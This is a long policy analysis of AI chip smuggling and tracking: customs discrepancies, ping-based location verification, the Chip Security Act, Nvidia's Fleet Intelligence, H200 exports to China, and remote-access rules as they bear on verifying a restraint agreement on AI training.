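Customs data can be used to check for smuggling without guessing about dealers or detection. A server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's export records and China's import records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

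Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Importers usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they think the goods are going, so servers that went openly through Hong Kong could account for some of the gap. But the gap is large, and it appears where other evidence suggests looking for smuggling. By March 2025, Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The servers were worth $13 million, about 0.4% of the gap, and were bound for another Asian country, which the record does not name.

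At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy very roughly 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. This is good evidence that smuggling goes well beyond a few small shipments. It can't confirm the median of 660,000, because it covers a single route and some of the servers may also appear in the public cases.

Nvidia has said that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. That claim predates the Supermicro indictment and is now untenable as a general statement, because people have pleaded guilty. Nvidia could more defensibly say that diversion is a small part of its business. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, 280,000 chips, is less than 5% of the 6 million that Nvidia expected to sell that year. But 280,000 untracked chips would still be a large number for anyone enforcing a limit on AI training.

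### What a cooperating China could find

All these chips are missing from the sales records that Nvidia and the US government can see, but they may appear in China's records. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so owners and dealers have had little reason to hide them from Beijing. Chinese customs officials recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, so Barnett's claim that smuggled chips leave no formal records seems too strong for the Chinese side of the border.

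C4ADS reviewed Chinese government records covering about six months and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A government with police powers could also demand the dealers' accounts.

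Training a large model also requires bringing many chips together, or at least connecting them. Cotton and Huizenga repeat a US official's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably in one data centre in an autonomous region of China. If so, some of the most important smuggled chips are in a building that Chinese officials could easily find.

Smaller lots would be much harder to find. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many sellers interviewed by the Wall Street Journal handled only dozens a month. An owner of 250 H100s could reach the draft's limit in about four months, and Scher and colleagues doubt that investigators would reliably find a site of that size. To leave fewer than a thousand of 660,000 H100e untracked, China would have to find more than 99.8% of them. Many owners would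 also start hiding their chips once a regime threatened to restrict how they could be used. Promising these owners that they could keep any chips they declared, as the draft promises owners generally, would probably help.

If China declared 500,000 H100e of smuggled chips, it would have to convince the United States that it had declared them all. That total is well inside Epoch AI's interval, but so is 1.5 million, which would mean China was hiding twice as much as it had declared. American officials couldn't tell these two cases apart from the evidence they have now.

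Washington could try to estimate how many chips are in China by subtracting those located elsewhere from the total ever made. But if 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) is 3% of the world's stock, the total is about 22 million, and a 1% error in that count would be 220,000 H100e, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about ten weeks. This method might reveal a huge hidden stockpile, but not one of a few thousand chips. Location verification could help find chips that support it, though it would come too late for most of those already smuggled. To find the others, Washington would have to rely on inspectors inside China, informants and its own intelligence services.

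## Checking where a chip is: signal timing and the Chip Security Act

An invoice or customs entry shows where a chip was supposed to go at the time of sale. Location verification would let a regulator check where the chip is months later. The method with the most support, called ping-based or delay-based verification, measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back.

### How a ping limits the distance

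Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought a thousand Nvidia chips, and BIS wants to know whether they are still in Malaysia. For each chip, the check would work like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place nearby, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip produced the reply, and did so after receiving the number.
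4. The server works out from its own clock how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km. But the regulator could rely on that shorter limit only if the whole route was fibre, and a smuggler might use faster microwave links instead.

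Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out China on either assumption. Ruling out China is harder near the border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need the reply in under a millisecond, and any time the chip takes to produce its signature makes it look further away.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, and routing the traffic through another country only adds time. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, so a chip in Shanghai cannot appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply proves very little, because it could come from a chip in China or from one in Kuala Lumpur that was delayed by its owner or a congested network.

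When several servers query the chip, each reply time gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them. An owner who delayed every reply would widen the circles, perhaps until they covered the globe. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such delays would themselves look suspicious.

All of this depends on the chip's key staying secret. If smugglers could copy the key, they could put it on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would sign replies promptly while the chip worked in Shanghai. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Someone with highly specialised tools might still be able to remove it. If each chip has its own key, they would have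 to repeat the work for every chip, and that would deter a dealer more than a government.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel also warn that people with physical access could extract keys. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### Comparing pings with the alternatives

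*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways of checking where exported chips are. Feldgoise explains the findings in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

The CSET researchers sorted the methods into five groups: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, software that keeps an inventory of an owner's chips, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning (GPS), estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings. GPS is a poor choice for data centres because its signals often can't get through the walls and are fairly easy to fake.

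Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they estimated how much physical inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each method would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

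That result is strong, but it depends on the assumptions behind the scenarios, and nobody has yet seen how smugglers would respond to a large ping system. Because the measure is chips found per dollar, a method could also score highest and still miss most of the diverted chips. Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations" and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

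The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case show why it would help to have both inspections and signal timing checks. A box with a copied label may fool an inspector, but it has no working chip to sign a reply. If a real chip fails to reply, someone has to go and find out why.

Pinging chips to check their location would be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so the two estimates are inconsistent unless the system uses mostly rented servers or far fewer of them. A demonstration on H100s did use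 rented Google servers. Even $12.5 million would be about $2 for each of the 6 million AI chips that Nvidia expected to sell in 2025.

Finding people to act on the results would be a bigger problem. BIS is badly underfunded, according to AI Frontiers, and a list of suspicious chips is of little use to an agency that can't investigate them.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

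According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Cotton's bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export. The bill did not specify which mechanism to use. Exporters would also have had to report any credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The Chip Security Act set a deadline of 180 days after enactment, which some critics thought unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters replied that no redesign was necessary. Petrie, who used to write firmware (the software built into hardware) at Intel, thought a firmware update would be enough and would take little work. IAPS estimated that setting up the system could take as little as six months, according to Transformer.

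In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. The same month, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the tracking requirements and to get a review of their technical feasibility before legislating.

By November 2026 the Senate had put the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach it to the final version. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

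The version Scott approved would direct the Commerce Department to require what Eastland calls "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could therefore choose inventory monitoring, even though CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough. According to Infobae, the text would also accept site inspections and sworn statements from companies, though a shell company set up to smuggle chips would presumably sign a false statement.

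Whether the law has much effect will therefore depend on the standards Commerce writes. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four of its criteria, which for now would mean pings or physical inspections.

The Act also would not let anyone switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong country. According to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, the bill explicitly does not require kill switches or geofencing (limits on what a chip can do outside a permitted area).

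### Whether Nvidia could do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the requirements in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted as if they could obviously meet them, though they never put anything in writing. Infobae, which relays his account, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

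The public evidence mostly supports Foster's account, though he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has confirmed what he says he heard. By May 2025, Nvidia had acknowledged that it was technically feasible to develop a system for sending limited information about a chip's location. By that December, it had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

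The association spoke for other chipmakers too, and it was fair to call a worldwide system untested. But Nvidia had shown people a working version three months earlier, so "potentially infeasible" was hard to defend as a description of what the company could do with its newest chips.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. Customers install a small open-source program on their servers, which sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia manages (NVIDIA, 2026). The service is mainly for running data centres. It reports faults, temperatures, power consumption and how busy each chip is, keeps an inventory, and checks that the hardware and firmware are genuine.

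At first, customers could choose not to install it. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. If the true figure was close to that, it was less than 2% of the number Nvidia expected to sell in 2025 alone.

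It isn't clear how the required version will locate chips. In December 2025, Nvidia described a method that involved signal delays. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress*, Feldgoise says Fleet Intelligence is good at confirming a chip's identity but not so good at locating it, because it relies on IP addresses. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and databases match addresses to places. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said which method the audits will use or when the requirement will take effect.

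IP addresses are much easier to fake than short signal delays. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding 32 Nvidia B300 chips behind IP addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that the finding was not definitive, because a proxy could route traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. A smuggler could do the reverse and send a Shanghai data centre's traffic through an address in Malaysia.

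Fleet Intelligence also does not give its data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock on its own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Nvidia manages the cloud service that collects the data, so this seems to be a policy choice rather than a technical limit. Enforcement therefore depends on BIS requesting the records and comparing them with the customer's purchases.

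Such a comparison could expose a gap like Megaspeed's, but only if whoever makes it knows how many chips the customer bought. In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia reportedly gave US officials the wrong figure. That reported error is a good argument for a central register of chips, which IAPS recommends combining with location checks.

The new requirement also covers only neoclouds. A shell company that buys servers from a reseller and sends them to China would have no reason to install anything. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. If the law had required those chips to respond to a server in Malaysia every week, BIS could have learned within days of their leaving that something was wrong.

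### Privacy, security and trust

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a ping would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with a chip, or even exactly where the chip was. A regulator would learn only that it was within a certain distance of a server. Opponents of location verification have compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given officials a way into encrypted communications, but the comparison doesn't fit pings very well. Nvidia's chosen tool, Fleet Intelligence, is more intrusive than pings would be because it collects much more, including how heavily customers use their chips.

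Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist in Washington, makes a broader case against the bill in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Hoefer argues that a tracking system would give attackers a new target, that people could disable pings or route them through proxies, and that law-abiding companies would bear most of the cost.

He is wrong about proxies if the system measures delays, for the reason already given. His security concern is stronger, because any new firmware function may contain mistakes, and a database of where valuable chips are would interest thieves and spies. Storing only rough locations would reduce the second risk. He is also right that people could disable the pings.

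Hoefer also observes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and a ping cannot show which.

One objection to location checks is that foreign customers may avoid American chips if they think the US government is watching them. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, which the company denies exist. Transformer notes that suspicion could help competitors such as Huawei, though it considers them far behind in quality and scale. But IAPS suggests that location checks could allow the United States to sell chips to more countries by reducing the need for broad bans and licence requirements.

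The trust objection seems manageable for export controls while buyers have few good alternatives. Nvidia's own requirement for foreign neoclouds suggests that the company now agrees, or at least that it worries more about Congress than about losing those customers.

Trust would be much harder to establish under a restraint regime, because China and the United States would both have to believe the results. An American company designs most of the chips, and China might suspect it of keeping copies of the chips' keys. The United States could then use the copies to have a few ordinary computers answer in place of chips it had moved to a secret site. The two states would therefore need to agree on who creates the keys and who runs the servers, and neither the Act nor Fleet Intelligence deals with that.

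### A chip that doesn't answer

Export enforcement can work with a lot of information missing. Feldgoise describes its goal as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. BIS needs leads to do this, and a small sample may provide one. If a company has diverted a fifth of an order of 10,000 chips, a random check of 30 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one diverted chip.

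A restraint regime has much less room for error, because a thousand missing H100s could be used to break the draft agreement's training limit. Nearly every chip would have to respond to location checks, or there would have to be a good explanation for why it didn't.

Chips can fail to respond to a location check for many innocent reasons. They may be in a warehouse, as Nvidia said of Megaspeed's missing chips, or they may be switched off, broken or behind a firewall. If 1% of a single year's 6 million chips did not respond for such reasons, 60,000 chips would be unaccounted for. BIS could look for customers with thousands of unresponsive chips and ignore the rest, but inspectors under a restraint regime could not, because 60,000 chips would be enough to break the limit in half a day.

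The operators of a hidden cluster would also deliberately keep it offline. Chips training a model have to communicate with one another, but they don't need an outside connection if they are all in one building. A ping system would show that the chips had stopped responding and roughly where they had last been, but not where they were now.

Older chips are another gap. According to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 demonstration suggests that Hopper chips could take part in pings if their owners updated them, but the owners of smuggled H100s would be very unlikely to do so.

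The Act would also apply only to exports, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States. That makes sense for stopping smugglers. But under an agreement to limit AI development, China would want the same assurance about American data centres that the United States wanted about Chinese ones, and both would want it about chips designed by Huawei or other companies.

How often location checks are needed depends on their purpose. Barnett says a restraint regime needs location verification that is always on. The possible speed of hidden training runs supports him. With monthly checks, a thousand missing chips could almost finish a forbidden run before anyone noticed they were gone, and 10,000 chips could finish one in three days. For smuggling investigations, which often take years, monthly checks would be a great improvement on what BIS has now.

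Constant checking would regularly produce false alarms. At the failure rate that Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 training run, a stock of ten million chips would have about 4,800 failures a day. Not all of these would stop a chip from responding, and many would last only minutes. But if even a quarter of them put a chip out of contact for a day, more than a thousand chips would be out of contact at any time for this reason alone, and a cheat could try to pass off missing chips as broken ones.

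Inspectors could manage this more easily if the chips were already in declared sites, as the draft agreement requires, because they could check in person. Pings would then help mostly between visits and while chips were in transit. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose something stricter next year. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, so a chip out of contact might eventually be useless to whoever had it.

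## Lawful exports and the spread of chips to more owners

Most AI chips are neither smuggled nor hidden. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies combined had just over 5%.

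AI computing power is just as concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That estimate counts chips by location, regardless of owner. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and anything Chinese companies rent abroad.

The owners of AI chips are often not their users. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and reports that Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. For tracking, though, the owner matters more than the user, because the owner has the purchase records and controls the hardware. The US government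 could start to locate 14 million H100e by asking five companies.

Lawful exports give chips to other owners, some of them in countries that might never join a restraint regime.

### Small owners in a fast-growing market

The five companies' share of the stock is rising, but the stock is growing so fast that everyone else's holdings are growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e. If the other owners still had 37% of it at the end of 2024, they held about 2.5 million H100e then and 5.8 million a year later. Their computing power, which is what counts for a training limit, more than doubled even though their share fell.

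Some of these other owners are also large. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025, mostly in two data centres that are too large to overlook. Small clusters spread among many owners are harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in only 86 sites, which a modest team of inspectors could visit. Epoch AI has not mapped the other 56%. If just 1% of a stock of 20 million H100e were in clusters of 100 H100e each, inspectors would have 2,000 such clusters to find.

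If each owner had a 1% chance of failing to declare its chips, through dishonesty, bankruptcy or bad records, an average of a thousand chips would go missing whether one company owned 100,000 or a thousand companies owned 100 each. But the single company would probably declare everything, and if it didn't, 100,000 chips would be hard to hide. Among the thousand small owners, some failures would be almost certain, and the missing clusters would be about the size that Scher and colleagues expect investigators to struggle to find. Someone would still have to buy up those clusters or link them over the internet to break the draft agreement's ban within a month, so the small owners are a problem mainly if a larger cheat can use their chips.

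Small owners also create more work for the regime, which must organise a shipment, and perhaps settle a dispute, for every cluster that has to move to a larger site.

Chips may also spread as they age. Tang and Tran mention in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that US data centres are already decommissioning H200s, the successor to the H100. If their owners sell them, the chips could move from a few well-documented sites to many obscure ones.

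### What happened to the H200s

The largest recent test of lawful exports to China involved the H200, which has about the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

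According to Tang and Tran, exporters had to certify that the sales would not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China would not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. They also had to identify the final users, including remote users, and prevent resale. The chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allowed the government to collect its 25% as a tariff.

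Some researchers estimated that these terms would let China buy just under a million H200s. That would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies lawfully owned at the end of 2025. Very little of it arrived:

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Estimated ceiling under the US rule | Just under 1 million |
| Nvidia's reported stockpile, built largely for China | About 500,000 |
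| Beijing's reported approvals in January, for three companies | More than 400,000 |
| Reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 |

The figures for orders and approvals come from Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026). By May, the US government had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the buyers pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In July, Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

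Beijing was therefore the main obstacle. It wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and reportedly worried that someone could tamper with Nvidia's chips as they passed through the United States. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that when some chips arrived in August, regulators told buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong. One company's full allowance, by then said to be 100,000 chips, would need about 125 megawatts. Hong Kong's data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, and the cluster meant to relieve the shortage of capacity will not open until 2029.

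By November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland. It still made $2.4 billion in three months by selling less advanced chips to China.

Even 20,000 H200s could exceed the draft's training limit in about a day and a half. But they are among the easiest chips in China to account for, because the United States licensed the buyers and China approved the purchases. Both governments have their own records of the sales and could compare them, which matters because they are the two that would most need to trust each other. The records would not prove where the chips are now. Tang and Tran point out that buyers can redirect chips after import and that American officials have little ability to check.

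### Sales with no licence

Some lawful sales are much harder to reconstruct. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance to close a licensing gap. The gap may have let subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence for almost a year, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. The department appears to have created the gap in May 2025, when it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing.

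Nobody has published a count of these sales. Freifeld reports in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thinks Chinese companies bought the chips "very likely at scale". The new guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. Such a purchase is harder to record in a register than a licensed H200 sale in Beijing, because BIS would have received no application naming the buyer.

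Sales figures by country are also a poor guide to where chips are used. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

In July 2025 the Trump administration drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, as Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025) reported. BIS released a broader rule, covering four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the rule's licence requirement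 if they report each transaction monthly, giving the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product and the quantity.

These reports could be a useful start to a register, though they cover only new transactions in five countries. The exemption will probably also keep ownership concentrated. An adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* expects the rule to hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and government projects that want their own chips, and to affect firms that rent from an American cloud company less. More of the region's demand should therefore go to the companies that already own most of the chips.

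Chip buyers in the Gulf states are fairly easy to count, because they are few, licensed and have large data centres. It is harder to tell whether their governments would agree to restrict them. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, recalls in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the United States brought the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under chip licensing in 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, both with close ties to their governments, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. With that many chips, either company could exceed the draft's limit in less than a day.

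### Selling chips or renting them out

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one. Until November 2026, US export controls applied to shipments of hardware, so Chinese companies could lawfully train models on Blackwell chips in Malaysian data centres. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) says some of these companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad before the new rule came out.

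Renting out chips instead of selling them makes it much easier to limit training later. The cloud provider keeps the chips in its own data center, already measures customers' use in order to bill them, and can cut them off. A later change of policy would not recover chips already sold to foreign buyers.

Renting out chips keeps the hardware within reach of a future regime, but it does not restrict the models that customers train before the regime begins. A foreign customer can train any model the chips allow and send it home over an ordinary internet connection.

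Customers can also hide behind intermediaries. This seriously weakens export controls, which depend on who the customer is. It should matter less under a restraint regime, where inspectors at the data centre would look for forbidden training runs whoever the customer is.

The November rule is meant to control the renting of advanced chips by restricting their export. Anyone needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies worldwide, and it covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions.

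The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That may be low enough to keep Chinese companies from renting frontier-sized clusters, which is what BIS wants. It would help the draft agreement much less, because 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days.

A customer could also rent from several providers. Ten rentals of 700 H100s each could reach the draft's limit in about four days if the customer could make them work together efficiently. The rule counts linked data centres as one, but a provider may not know that its customer is using other sites. Tang and Tran report that several members of their working group thought thresholds might have to be ten times lower if customers could split a job across ten clusters. Cloud companies would then have to examine the activity of far more customers, including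 universities and start-ups.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, are also exempt. Operators have to notify BIS and use the computing power only for this purpose. Many recommender systems are now large transformers, as Epoch AI notes, so they use the same sort of model and hardware as the work BIS wants to restrict. Without some way of monitoring the chips, officials would have to trust operators' statements about how they use them.

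### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. This power would matter most for data centres inside the United States, which hold almost three-quarters of AI computing power, because a condition attached to an export does not naturally apply to a chip that never left the country. Tang and Tran read the bill as one attempt to settle whether a foreign customer's use of such a chip falls under export law.

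The bill was not among the three that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence package in December. One of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, contains its own provisions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. It would also block sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China for at least 18 months.

As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain export licences, and Congress could block them during that time by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The procedure resembles the one for major arms sales. If the president vetoed the resolution, Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. The notices might matter more than the power to block sales, since Congress would learn from them who was buying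 which chips.

Tang and Tran warn that if renting chips through the cloud becomes more restricted, some customers may buy hardware instead, including smuggled hardware. That would make the chips harder to track, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is in a known building with an identifiable owner, while a smuggled chip may be anywhere in China.

### How widely to sell

Commercial and strategic arguments for wide export are often made together. China once provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue, according to *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reports Nvidia and its rival AMD's argument that broad restrictions would shut American companies out of the Chinese market and encourage China to develop its own chips faster. Supporters of licensed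 sales add that tight conditions can protect security without driving customers to Chinese competitors.

Restricting exports can also damage diplomatic relations. CNA reports that lenders had put data-centre deals in Malaysia on hold even before the November rule, because nobody could tell them when chips would arrive. Governments that have built their AI plans around American hardware may resent the uncertainty, and Washington would need their help to track chips.

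The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot make enough chips to replace American ones abroad, and that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips at home whatever Washington sells. It believes refusing to sell powerful chips to China is the best way to preserve the American lead in the short term. Anthropic likewise urged the administration in 2025 to maintain American control over the global distribution of AI infrastructure.

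The H200 episode gives some support to sceptics of wide export. Beijing refused most of the chips on offer, and Tang and Tran see no sign that the policy has changed its plans to replace foreign hardware. The episode doesn't settle whether exports slow China's own chipmaking, but American sellers can't make China dependent on chips it won't let in.

All these arguments are about helping the United States stay ahead. Someone who wants to keep limits on AI development possible would weigh them differently. Foreign buyers who depend on the United States for new and replacement chips would have a reason to cooperate with inspectors, which is an argument for selling to them. But each sale also adds chips that the inspectors would have to find.

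The terms of sale seem to matter more than the volume. A hundred thousand chips in one American-owned data centre in Malaysia, with monthly reports to BIS, would be easier to track than 5,000 sold through resellers to unrecorded buyers. Renting chips to foreign customers through American cloud companies would still earn revenue and keep those customers on American technology. The main losers would be countries that want AI infrastructure of their own.

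### Which buyers would join a restraint regime

No government that buys large numbers of chips has said it would join such a regime, so the best evidence of whether they would is how they have responded to American export controls.

Singapore looks the most cooperative. Wong says that his government knows exactly how advanced chips are deployed in the country's data centres and can facilitate American checks. It worked with US officials on an inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but promises to act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. Malaysia's trade minister has told data-centre operators to comply with the November rule, and Malaysia plans to make them disclose their chip imports and power use, which would be valuable under any regime.

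Singapore and Malaysia both have strong reasons to help, however. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and the operators need American chips. The Commerce Department has also warned that it may impose import restrictions or blacklist companies in countries that tolerate evasion. Both countries are accepting checks to keep chips coming, whereas a restraint regime would use checks to limit what they do with the chips and could offer them much less in return.

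The Gulf governments would probably find this harder, because they have made AI part of their national plans and have close ties to the companies that own the chips. But those ties would also make an agreement easier to carry out, since a government that joined could give orders to a handful of companies. The US also has some leverage over these governments because they depend on its licences.

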